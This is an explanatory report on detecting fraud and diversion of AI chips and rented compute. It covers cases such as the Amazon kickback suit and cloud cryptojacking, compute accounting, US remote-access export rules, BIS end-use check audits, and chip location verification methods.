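In the civil case, the trial judge dismissed most of Amazon's claims in April 2023 because the company had not shown the properties' market value. The appeal court reversed that decision in September 2025. It held that Amazon could claim a loss if it had paid more than it would have without the kickbacks, even if the price did not exceed market value. A jury could still count the lack of market-value evidence against Amazon.

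The appeal court's test suits this kind of fraud better, because a comparison with market rents would seldom reveal such a kickback. The fees to the trust were about 1.2% of the authorised lease payments, and two honest valuers could easily differ by more than that.

Amazon settled with the two managers in October 2026. Both apologised and acknowledged receiving personal payments tied to data-centre deals they had handled, according to Bishop and Stiffler (2026) in *Amazon ends its six-year legal fight with former AWS managers*. A joint statement says Nelson broke Amazon's code of conduct, according to Antena 3's *FBI-ul i-a bătut la ușă, iar Amazon i-a dat soțul în judecată*, which relays a New York Times report. Prosecutors never charged Nelson.

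Outside investors, by contrast, need to check whether the developer has put in the money it promised, and a bank statement is better evidence of that than the developer's word. In a separate SEC case, a jury found Watson and Northstar liable for defrauding investors in 11 property projects, according to Bisnow's *Northstar Commercial Partners And CEO Brian Watson Found Liable For Securities Fraud*. Watson had made false statements about investing his own money in the projects.

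### Chips as loan security

Lenders now accept AI chips as security for very large loans. Exame's *Como chips de IA viraram lastro para para empréstimos e dívidas bilionárias* (2026) describes a loan of up to $8.5 billion that the cloud company CoreWeave announced in March 2026. A subsidiary set up for the purpose owns the chips and borrows the money, and repayment relies on a contract to supply computing to Meta. Keeping the chips in a subsidiary makes it easier to see which chips secure which loan, but the lender still has to check that the chips exist and that nobody else has a claim to them.

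In the rack example, a lender that advanced 80% of the price of 500 racks would have lent $400 million. With only 460 racks on site, the loan would equal 87% of the equipment's price. If the borrower then pledged the same racks to a second lender for another $400 million, $460 million of equipment would secure $800 million of debt. If the lenders shared the equipment equally, each would recover at most 57.5 cents per dollar lent, and probably less, because used chips lose value quickly.

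There appears to be no publicly documented case of a borrower pledging the same AI chips to two lenders, but creditors have alleged double pledging in other industries. Bloomberg's *MFS Creditors Warn of £930 Million Shortfall* reports such claims against Market Financial Solutions, a British mortgage firm that collapsed in early 2026. Similar accusations followed the 2025 failures of First Brands, a car-parts supplier, and Tricolor, a car lender.

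This absence of cases is not very reassuring, because a borrower who keeps paying both lenders gives neither a reason to look. Lenders tend to discover double pledging when the borrower fails and both try to seize the same goods. Lending against AI chips on this scale is only a few years old, and most of the loans are to borrowers that have not failed. Lenders could find duplicates earlier by having a third party compare their lists of serial numbers, and they would not have to reveal the rest of their business to each other.

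Lenders also care about where the chips are. In a $43 billion financing deal, a trust buys chips and leases them to SpaceX. Some lenders fear that SpaceX will send the chips into orbit, where nobody could repossess them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. SpaceX has said it will use them only on Earth, but it is unclear whether the contract requires this.

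Loan filings have helped to locate chips that needed a US licence to enter China. Business Today's *Nvidia Blackwell chips surface at Shanghai data centre linked to blacklisted Megaspeed* reports that Bloomberg found serial numbers in Shanghai loan filings in November 2026. A company called Shanghai Shuoyao had pledged a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. A second company had listed a GB200 server at the same site against a 90 million yuan loan.

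A public warranty database identified Gigabyte as the maker of the GB300 rack, according to Indulge Express' *Nvidia's Blackwell chips surface in China*. The database did not show who first bought the rack or how it reached Shanghai. Shuoyao acknowledged providing services to Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company under investigation, but there is no evidence that Megaspeed diverted this hardware.

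According to earlier filings, another Chinese company pledged servers in Shanghai in January 2025. A person familiar with the original sale matched some of the serial numbers to machines that Dell had sold to Aperia, a Singapore company. RedState's *Dell Sold the Servers in Singapore* (2026), a partisan commentary that relays Bloomberg's reporting, adds that Dell stopped selling to Aperia in February 2025 because it suspected diversion. Singapore arrested Aperia's chief executive that month on charges of defrauding server suppliers. He pleaded not guilty, and Aperia denies wrongdoing.

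These filings are good evidence of location because the borrower had a reason to be accurate. A lender wants to know which machines it can seize, so a borrower who gives false serial numbers may not get the loan. A buyer who signs an end-use statement for an exporter has the opposite incentive. BIS could routinely check open foreign loan registers against sellers' serial numbers. But this method will miss equipment that nobody has borrowed against, and borrowers may try to keep serial numbers out of the filings now that reporters have used them.

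### Overruns, delays and circular financing

A budget overrun can look like theft, because the owner has spent more than planned without getting a larger building. Investigators should compare the overspend with approved design changes and with prices at the time of purchase. A higher cable bill has an innocent explanation if copper rose by 30% and all the invoiced cable is on site, but not if the price was steady and half the cable is missing. Kickbacks are harder to distinguish from overruns, because the goods arrive and only the price is too high. To detect them, investigators need records of the supplier's payments to third parties, as in the Amazon case.

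Delay produces the opposite pattern, in which the accounts list equipment that isn't yet doing any computing. The utility can confirm when it expects to connect the site, and an inspector can confirm that the racks are still there. A delay is more suspicious if the contractor keeps collecting progress payments.

Circular financing is harder to judge from bank records. Suppose a chip designer invests $1 billion in a cloud company, which spends the money on the designer's chips. The cash returns to the designer, as it might in a sham sale, but the arrangement can be legal if the chips are real and both companies report it properly. It may still be a poor investment if the cloud company has few customers of its own. An auditor should therefore trace the cash and also check that the chips arrived and that independent customers pay to use them.

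Jiji Press' *Ex-Execs of AI Developer Alt Found Guilty over Window-Dressing* reports that in May 2026 a Tokyo court convicted two former executives of the Japanese AI developer Alt over about ¥11 billion in fictitious sales. The court gave both suspended prison sentences and fined the company ¥300 million. Prosecutors have also indicted two former presidents, Jiji Press adds. An investor who saw only Alt's reported sales could have mistaken it for a fast-growing company. Asking a random sample of its customers what they had bought, and whether they used it, would have tested its growth better.

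## Cloud credits and rented computing

Alt's investors needed to know whether its customers were real. A cloud provider meters its machines closely, so it can be sure that somebody is using them, but it may not know who that is or what they are computing.

### From award to bill

A start-up or research group applies for cloud credits by describing itself and its planned work. If the provider approves, it adds the credits to one account, usually with an expiry date. When the holder reserves machines, the provider deducts the price of each hour from the balance. Once the balance runs out, the provider stops the machines or starts charging a bank card. Publicly funded supercomputing centres work in much the same way, though they often award hours of machine time instead of dollars.

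The cloud provider collects several records. It bills AI work by the accelerator-hour, which is one AI chip rented for one hour.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who opened the account, who pays, where users log in from | Who owns the company, and who else has the password |
| Allocation | Which chips the account reserved, and when | Whether the chips did any work |
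| Billed accelerator-hours | What the provider charged or deducted | Whether the customer has paid, and what it ran |
| Utilisation | How hard the chips worked | Which project kept them busy |
| Power | How much electricity the servers drew | Whose work it was, if customers share a server |

Holders of cloud credits cannot withdraw them as cash, so one dishonest way to profit is to resell them. A start-up with $100,000 of credits and little use for them might let another company run its jobs on the account for $30,000. The provider loses a customer that might have paid full price, and the provider's identity record still lists the start-up. The most likely signs would be logins from new places or a sudden change in the type of machine used.

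If the rightful holder uses a cloud credit for an undeclared purpose, the identity record is accurate and only the work differs from what was declared. In other cases, an intermediary opens and pays for an account on behalf of a hidden customer, perhaps one the provider would have refused. The hidden customer has been there from the first day, so there is no change in behaviour to detect. Account theft does change how the account is used, and the owner will usually complain about the bill. But the owner of a prepaid credit may get no bill, and may notice the theft only when the balance runs out.

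### Mining on other people's machines

Investigators may not know at first whether an intruder or the account holder is misusing an account. One researcher mined bitcoin on supercomputers funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Mining means doing calculations for a cryptocurrency network, which pays in new coins. According to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout Memorandum* (2021), staff at one computing centre noticed odd activity in his account on a weekend, including an open connection to a site abroad. They cut the connection and considered whether someone had broken into the account. The researcher told them he had started the jobs himself for his research, but the jobs turned out to be mining bitcoin.

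The centre alerted the other NSF supercomputing centres, and one of them found that he had been mining there too, from his home and office computers in another state. His own institution found that he had mined litecoin, another cryptocurrency, on its machines. Both centres froze the accounts of his whole research group, so colleagues who may have done nothing wrong also lost access.

He had used more than $152,000 of public computing to mine about 78 bitcoins. CoinDesk's *US Government Bans Researcher for Supercomputer Bitcoin Mining* (2014) puts their value at the time at $8,000 to $10,000, or five to seven cents for each dollar of computing. He said he had been testing the computers, but neither university had authorised any tests, according to the inspector general's report to Congress, quoted in Fox News' *NSF suspends researcher who misused supercomputers to mine bitcoins*. The logs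 showed what he had done, but investigators did not find enough evidence of unauthorised access for a prosecution, presumably because he had a valid login. He agreed to a voluntary exclusion and community service.

Charles O. Parks III, a cryptocurrency influencer from Nebraska, obtained far more computing without any grant, running up more than $3.5 million of charges at two well-known cloud providers between January and August 2021. He used it to mine nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency. He registered many accounts under different names and companies, according to *Crypto Influencer Sentenced to Prison for Multi-Million Dollar “Cryptojacking” Scheme*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York. He also persuaded the providers to raise his computing limits and, according to the office's earlier *Nebraska Man Indicted for Multi-Million Dollar "Cryptojacking" Scheme* (2024),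 to let him pay later.

The providers asked Parks about questionable data usage and his growing unpaid balances, but he deflected. He told one provider that he was building an online training company to serve 10,000 students at once, but he had no company or students. The provider could probably have tested this claim without reading any of his data, because a site with 10,000 students online sends out a lot of traffic, while mining keeps processors busy and sends out very little.

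Parks pleaded guilty to wire fraud in December 2024. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. It is not clear from the announcements which warning sign led to the investigation. A limit on unpaid use across all his accounts would have reduced the loss even if nobody had worked out what he was doing, but the provider would first have had to realise that the accounts belonged to the same person.

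Parks earned less than 30 cents for each dollar of computing. At that rate, mining on rented machines makes sense only if someone else is paying, so a provider that detects mining on a donated or unpaid account has good reason to step in. AI work is harder to judge because training a language model for a secret client uses the same chips in much the same way as training one for the declared project.

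Hidden customers can also be identified through their own paperwork. Introl's *Remote Access Security Act*, a vendor's blog post and a much weaker source than a court record, describes two Chinese universities that went through intermediaries. Shenzhen University reportedly spent about 200,000 yuan ($28,000) on Amazon cloud servers containing A100 and H100 chips, which Nvidia could not sell to China. Tender documents showed that Sichuan University planned to buy access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. The sums are small; at an assumed price of $3 per accelerator-hour, $28,000 rents one eight-chip server for about seven weeks. The rental may have been legal, since BIS had advised that a company renting out computing capacity was not exporting anything.

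### Counting operations

An auditor can also ask whether the amount of computing fits the declared project. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers report twice a year how much computation each large customer has used, measured in operations, the individual sums and multiplications a chip performs. They would calculate it as follows:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

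An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in AI training. Suppose a customer rents 1,000 of them for 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, and achieves 40% utilisation, meaning that the work runs at 40% of the chips' peak speed. The chips would perform 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 × 1,000, or about 1.0 × 10^24, operations. The customer would be billed for 720,000 accelerator-hours.

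The provider knows the number of chips and the hours precisely because it charges for them, but utilisation is much less certain. When a provider cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating the computation from power consumption or using a default figure, though a wrong default can hide a diversion.

Suppose a research group receives a credit to train a model that needs 1.0 × 10^24 operations. It uses 1,000 H100s for 30 days, and an auditor who assumes 40% utilisation finds that the hours match what the project needs. But the group's programmers achieve 50%, finish the model in 24 days and spend the other six running jobs for a paying client. The group has diverted 144,000 accelerator-hours, a fifth of the total and worth $432,000 at $3 an hour, without altering any records.

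Olken's correction for normal losses of rock and gravel had the same weakness. If the auditor could narrow plausible utilisation to between 40% and 42%, the group could hide only about 5% of its hours. Measuring utilisation helps, but the auditor has to know what the monitoring software measures. Some software reports the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, so a chip can score 100% while achieving only 40% of its peak speed.

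The auditor also needs to know the number format. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so assuming the wrong format could make the estimate wrong by a factor of two. Even an exact total of the computing used would not separate the group's own training from its client's. To separate them, the auditor needs the start and end times of each job and some evidence of which job produced the model.

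This section has so far assumed that the provider is honest. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the provider add up each customer's jobs and compare the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. This catches careless reporting, but a provider hiding a customer could leave that customer out of both figures, and they would still match.

A material balance for the whole hall is a stronger test. A hall with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours to account for in 30 days. Suppose the provider reports 6 million billed hours, 300,000 hours of maintenance and 900,000 idle hours. Those idle hours equal 1,250 chips running all month, enough for a large secret customer. If the racks reported as idle drew as much electricity as the busy ones, the provider would need to explain why.

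The auditor would want the chip count and the power readings from someone other than the provider. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Customs and the electricity company could then confirm the figures. But a total for the whole building would be too coarse, as with the 30 unpowered racks in the construction example, so the auditor would also need readings for individual racks.

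### The November 2026 limit on remote access

BIS now has a reason to ask for such figures. Besides the country licences described earlier, its November 2026 rule restricts renting. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre in any foreign country if it knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". The rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

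Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Multiplying by the number of bits makes speeds in different number formats comparable. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either its 16-bit speed (989 × 16) or its 8-bit speed (1,979 × 8). A total of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s, close to TechCrunch's published estimate of 750. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* gives about 330, but for Nvidia's more advanced chips. The two estimates are consistent if each newer chip scores about 36,000.

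At the price in the Earthmade indictment, 750 H100s would cost roughly $26 million, so this is a low limit for a commercial data centre. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an earlier rule that BIS never enforced would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

However, the limit applies to capacity, regardless of how long it is rented. A Chinese company that rents 750 H100s for a year at 40% utilisation stays just under the limit but performs about 9.5 × 10^24 operations, more than nine times as many as in the 30-day example. The allocation log is therefore more useful than the bill for checking compliance, because an auditor needs to know how many chips the restricted companies could use at any one moment.

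Operators cannot avoid the limit just by dividing a customer's chips between buildings, because BIS counts the chips across "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data so that they operate as one. It is less clear whether BIS also combines the chips used by different customers. The National Law Review refers to access by "a company" from a restricted country, and Holland & Knight to access by "companies", so a cautious operator would count all such customers' chips together.

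The rule also covers a customer with no restricted owner if it trains models for, or supplies them to, a company that has one. Holland & Knight note that suppliers therefore have more to find out. Ownership registers will not show this link, because it is a contract between two private firms.

The supplier does most of the checking, but indirectly, through the data centre. It must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks, including whether restricted companies or persons directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre can't or won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping, and BIS expects it to keep the records. These requirements make wilful ignorance a much weaker defence. They are less effective against a data centre that gives false answers, which it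 has an incentive to do because it earns rent from the customers it vouches for. Gujarat's pollution auditors had a similar conflict of interest.

Lawyers at Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), recommend that data centres not only check ownership but also get written statements of what each customer will use the chips for, use contracts that ban resale and allow audits, and keep a running total of capacity for each group of related customers. The running total would address the method Parks used, provided the data centre can tell which accounts are related.

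The operator remains responsible after delivery. If it later starts serving restricted companies above the limit, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the operator took no part in the original import. A supplier that ships without a licence must warn the recipient about this requirement. Data centres that were already above the limit when the rule appeared have until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, to obtain a licence.

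BIS also maintains that the older headquarters requirement already applies where a restricted company uses more than half of a data centre's computing capacity. Nvidia appears to have used a similar threshold. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* reports that in November 2026 Nvidia told data-centre operators that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese companies and still meet Nvidia's requirement, but that is more than six times the new limit.

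The licence requirement does not cover computing used only for a "commercial recommender system", which ranks or suggests products and content, provided the supplier files a report with BIS. This exemption will be especially difficult to police because the same chips can run a recommender system during the day and train a language model at night, and the allocation log and the bill would look identical. BIS would have to rely on the customer's word or examine the jobs. Katten adds that the rule's introduction seems to contradict the exemption, because it allows operators serving such systems to continue for 90 days but then requires a licence.

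The restriction may not survive in its present form. WilmerHale questions whether BIS has the legal authority for all of it, because BIS had earlier advised that renting out capacity was not an export. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have settled the matter. The House passed it in January 2026, but it has not become law.

### How much, but not what for

A customer's declared use can be compared with its line of business. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of a biological research laboratory that uses an unusually large amount of computing. The comparison takes little work and relies on public records, but they expect it to fail against a sophisticated buyer, who can set up or acquire a company whose business would justify heavy use.

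Someone has to look at the customer's programs and data to establish the purpose more directly. A drug company's data may include unpublished research and patient records, and an AI developer's model may be its most valuable asset. Many customers would refuse, or move to a provider that does not look. Avellar and Grunewald consider even their reports on quantities relatively invasive and would limit them to customers above a set amount of use. That limit is sensible, but they concede that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need exceptional amounts of computing.

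A provider can learn a fair amount before reading any private data. The NSF centre noticed a strange connection on a weekend, asked the user about it, and investigated further when his answer did not fit what it had seen. This approach places little burden on honest customers, but it depends on the misuse looking odd from outside, as mining often does and secret AI training may not.

Customers can also spread their work across several providers. A restricted company that rented 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres would have 2,100 chips without exceeding the limit at any one centre. Training one large model this way would be less efficient, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, and this is slow between distant sites. Many smaller experiments, or copies of a finished model answering users' questions, could run separately with little loss of efficiency.

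Avellar and Grunewald therefore want cloud providers to share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. The NSF case supports their proposal, since the second centre found the bitcoin mining only after the first had raised the alarm. But those centres shared a funder and did not compete for customers. Commercial providers would have to tell rivals something about who their customers are and how much they rent, and a customer wrongly flagged by one provider could be refused by all of them.

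## Inspections, document checks and location software in use

Sharing warnings among cloud providers is still only a proposal, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already sends officers abroad to make end-use checks. An officer visits the foreign buyer to confirm that it is a genuine business, has the goods and uses them as declared. BIS made 1,840 of these checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*.

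Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before the goods were shipped. BIS processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it made roughly one pre-shipment check for every 560 applications. The other 1,786 checks took place after shipment, when an officer can find that a server is missing but can seldom recover it.

### Staff and coverage

In July 2026 the head of BIS told Congress that his enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). The table shows what the agency has and what it has requested. The agency-wide figures come from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*, and the others from Kessler.

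| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency, budget | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement, budget | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement, positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

BIS enforcement had 247 positions in 2024, 76 more than in 2013, while licensing gained only one, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). Some of those positions may be vacant. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote that the Commerce Department had lost roughly 20% of its staff, and asked how many people had left BIS. The 20% is for the whole department, so it doesn't contradict Kessler.

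The number of checks depends largely on the number of officers abroad. BIS had 11 export control officers overseas in fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and made 2,988 checks over the two years, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026). If these officers made 88% of the checks, the share officers made in 2025, each made about 120 a year, often in several countries. At that pace, 65 officers could make about 7,800 checks a year, four times the 2025 total.

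Even that number would be small compared with the volume of trade. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) reports 642 post-shipment checks for 9.35 million exports to China and Hong Kong over five years, or about one check per 14,600 exports.

BIS objected to a similar comparison in the May audit. The objection was fair, because most US exports are outside its jurisdiction and goods such as soya beans don't need an officer's check. The share of exported AI servers that an officer has seen would be a more useful figure, but the annual report does not give it. The inspector general recommended that BIS work out how many high-risk shipments it needs to check. BIS refused, arguing that a target would push officers to rush. The auditors replied that BIS already sets itself annual targets for checks.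 The inspector general has the better argument, because BIS can't show that 65 officers would be enough unless it knows how many checks it needs.

### What the results mean

The annual report also omits the share of checks that went badly. The best recent figures come from the May audit, which covers 676 checks that BIS made in 2022 and 2023, mostly on goods that might have been bound for Russia or Belarus.

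| Rating | Meaning | Checks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer has the goods and complies with the rules | 544 | 80% |
| Unfavourable | Signs of diversion or another violation | 38 | 6% |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | 94 | 14% |

BIS adds the last two rows and presents the total, almost 20%, as evidence that its checks work. But an unverified check may mean only that the buyer has moved or ignored an email, or it may mean that the buyer never existed. One company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not answer the request and had no premises there. The officer recommended adding it to the Unverified List, a public list of foreign firms that BIS has been unable to vouch for, but nobody nominated it.

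BIS specialists choose shipments that look suspicious, so neither 6% nor 20% is an estimate of how much of US exporters' trade is diverted. The eight specialists who chose these shipments also used different methods. One searched records 12 months old, while another went back up to five years. They did not record why they picked each shipment, so it is impossible to tell whether 20% is a good yield.

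The State Department's checks on arms exports show how much the rate can vary between programmes. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense export checks find continued problems* reports that more than a third of the cases the department closed in fiscal year 2024 were unfavourable. The law firm's *Defense export checks find compliance improvements* reports that the share fell below a third in 2025. The two departments check different goods and each selects its own cases, so the difference in rates does not necessarily mean that arms dealers are less honest than buyers of electronics.

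The favourable ratings are harder to assess. The auditors examined 157 of the 676 checks, including all 132 with bad results but only 25 with favourable ones. In 111 of the 157, the case system lacked shipping records or evidence from the visit. Specialists later found documents for 79 of those, but for seven they found nothing, not even the officer's trip report. These gaps are good evidence of poor filing, but they reveal little about how often an officer approves a buyer that has diverted its goods. BIS does not appear to have measured that, which would require sending a second officer to a random sample of approved buyers, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat repeated the pollution auditors' readings.

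### When nobody follows up

BIS did not always act on bad results. Its rules require specialists to open an investigative lead after every unfavourable check, but they had not done so for 7 of the 38. After an unverified check, they must add the buyer to an internal watch list so that its next licence application gets a closer look. Of the 94 unverified buyers, they added 26 promptly, 53 after at least two months and 15 not at all. One addition took 706 days.

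The June audit found similar delays for China and Hong Kong. Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open, and 23 of those had never taken place. The case system cannot flag overdue checks, so supervisors have to look through the files one by one. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors.

BIS accepted the June audit's recommendations but disputed its conclusion that enforcement had been inadequate, arguing that end-use checks are only part of its work. In fiscal year 2025 the agency also detained 705 shipments and seized 232. Detentions and seizures stop goods before they leave, which for AI servers is more useful than discovering an empty warehouse later. But the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General pointed out in reply that end-use checks remain BIS's main way of finding out what happened to goods that did leave.

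### Overdue weapons inventories in Ukraine

The US Defense Department keeps a better record of what it should check. It must inventory by serial number certain sensitive weapons it gives to Ukraine, including Javelin and Stinger missiles and night-vision devices. In January 2024 its inspector general reported that, as of June 2023, inventories were overdue for $1.005 billion of the $1.699 billion of this equipment, or 59%.

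The inspector general blamed a shortage of American staff, wartime limits on where they could travel, and poor controls on the inventory database. The situation had already improved considerably since February 2023. Ukrainian forces had begun counting equipment near the front themselves, using US-supplied barcode scanners.

An overdue inventory does not mean that anyone has diverted the weapon. It may be in a depot that no American can visit, or a soldier may have fired it before anyone updated the database. The inspector general did not try to establish whether diversion had occurred, because that was outside the evaluation's scope. The 59% therefore measures how much is unknown, as BIS's unverified category does. The figure is not reassuring either, since a stolen missile would also appear in the database as overdue.

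The Defense Department could calculate this percentage because it had a list of every item and a deadline for each count. BIS has neither for AI servers. If BIS required serial numbers in the monthly reports that exporters now file for American-owned data centres abroad, it could at least publish the number of servers that nobody had seen for a year.

### Six ways to check where a chip is

Avellar and Grunewald rate six methods that BIS, exporters or private auditors could use within about a year. The ratings are their own judgement and do not come from trials in which someone tried to hide chips.

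| Method | Their rating | Access needed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Low | Papers only | Forged papers; resale abroad |
| Site visit | High | Entry to the data hall | The time between visits |
| Fixed cameras | Medium | Entry to install them | Anything out of view; false video |
| Directed video walkthrough | Medium | Staff with a camera | Staged scenes; false video |
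| Random return request | High | The chip itself, for a few days | Chips missing from the registry |
| Location verification | High | A network connection to the chip | Chips that are switched off |

Document tracing extends the three-way match and starts with the authorisation. The checker confirms that the licence, export filing, purchase order, invoice and end-use statement agree on the parties, the quantity and the destination before following the goods to the warehouse. A language model could do much of the reading. Avellar and Grunewald think the realistic aim is to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to banned customers, because the checker usually has no right to see a foreign reseller's books.

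Before a site visit, the operator sends the inspectors its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will meet them. On arrival, the inspectors confirm the staff's identities. They then pick machines at random, check the serial numbers against the list, look for signs of moved labels, and test whether the equipment works. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen the machines and attestation to confirm them.

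The high rating for site visits depends on those last steps. A visit that only counts labelled boxes deserves a low rating, since dummy servers allegedly passed such a count in August 2025. A visit can still be useful without a list of serial numbers. If a company has bought 5,000 servers and its only building has room for 500, the inspector can tell without reading any labels that most of the servers are elsewhere.

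Fixed cameras could cover the time between visits. The IAEA uses cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material. In a data hall, each camera would sign its footage with a secret key and be in view of at least one other camera, which would record anyone who covered or moved it. Laser scanners could guard the same area, so a forger would have to fool two kinds of sensor. But cameras cover only declared sites. The IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991 partly because it relied on inspecting declared facilities.

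In a video walkthrough, an employee carries the camera and the auditor chooses the route. The auditor might ask the employee to hold up a code, turn into a particular aisle or open a certain server. Unexpected requests make it harder to play a recording or generate a false scene, but they may become less effective as AI video tools improve. The employee also controls what happens out of shot. A walkthrough therefore seems most useful for following up a small discrepancy at a site that inspectors have already visited.

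### Asking for the chip back

With random return requests, BIS would draw serial numbers from a registry and tell each owner to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. Staff there would examine it for swapped labels and send it back. Inspectors would not have to visit the chips, so it would hardly matter if a random sample was scattered over hundreds of buildings.

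Although two days is a short deadline for a data centre, air freight within Asia is fast enough that a chip could arrive from a neighbouring country in time. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest requiring an established courier, whose records would help show where the parcel started.

They argue that the disruption would be small because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. Staff at one American supercomputing centre with 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 chips replaced about 0.45% of them a year. The argument works for a sample drawn worldwide. At that rate, a million chips would need about 4,500 replacements a year, and 300 return requests would add only 7%.

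The method is much weaker for testing a single site. To have a 95% chance of noticing that 5% of the chips in a 16,000-chip hall are missing, BIS would need to request 59 chips, when the hall normally replaces about 72 a year. A hall with 1,000 chips would have to send 57, though it normally replaces only four or five a year. Some of Nvidia's newer systems also mount two AI chips and a processor on one board, so the operator would have to send more than the chip BIS requested.

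The registry does not exist yet, and embassies would need secure storage and trained staff. Avellar and Grunewald propose starting with a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. The method deserves a trial because it is the only one of the six in which the inspector physically handles the chip.

### How location verification works

Location verification relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, about 300,000 km per second. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a message and times the reply. The signal has to go there and back, so

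maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose the operator of a data hall in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, says a certain chip is there. A landmark server in Singapore sends the chip a message and receives its reply 5 milliseconds later. The chip must be within 750 km of the server. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds.

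The timing is useful evidence only if the reply comes from the chip itself, which attestation ensures. The landmark server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its built-in secret key, and the server checks the signature. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and a nearby computer without the key cannot answer for a chip elsewhere.

A slow reply is much less informative than a fast one. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, possibly in Shenzhen, but it could also be in Kuala Lumpur on a congested network. An auditor should treat a slow reply as a reason to repeat the test from another landmark server, not as proof of diversion.

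Each extra millisecond the chip needs to sign its answer adds 150 km to the maximum distance. The method is therefore better at ruling out a distant country than one just across a border, unless landmark servers are close by. An auditor could get a narrower estimate by assuming typical internet speeds instead of the speed of light, but it would be less secure because some connections are faster than typical.

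Avellar and Grunewald warn that dishonest operators can manipulate the timing and that someone could take over a landmark server. They propose a dense network of landmark servers near high-risk countries and a registry of where each chip should be. They estimate that developing the chip software would cost under $1 million and running the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS's proposed site inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year for every million chips, so location verification would become cheaper relative to inspections as the number of chips grew.

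This method cannot detect servers in transit or storage, because a chip can respond only when it is switched on. Many of the diversions in the court cases allegedly happened at that stage.

A server's failure to respond to a location check can still be informative if there is a deadline. A rule might require every exported server to respond within, say, 60 days of delivery. Super Micro's customer would then have had to explain why thousands of servers had never been switched on, without BIS needing to visit the warehouse first. Honest buyers still waiting for power would also miss the deadline, but they could show an inspector the servers in their crates.

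### Nvidia's software

Developers have demonstrated a basic version of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100, according to Avellar and Grunewald and to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which shows that the chip can do its part of the check. No published field trial appears to have measured how often the method places a chip in the wrong country or fails to confirm a truthfully declared location, so the high rating is still a forecast.

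Nvidia announced its own location software in December 2025. A customer installs a program on its servers, which reports on the chips to Nvidia. Nvidia then estimates the chips' location from the communication delay and other data, as HWSW's *Nehezíti az Nvidia a chipcsempészek dolgát* explains. This gives an approximate area, not a street address. Nvidia planned to offer the software first on its Blackwell chips and left open whether older ones would follow.

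The software was optional, so it was almost useless against smugglers. A buyer planning to send chips to China would not install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use the tool, now called Fleet Intelligence. The neoclouds can then show Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang's Congress grilling* reports that Fleet Intelligence already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That is about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that all makers are estimated to have produced.

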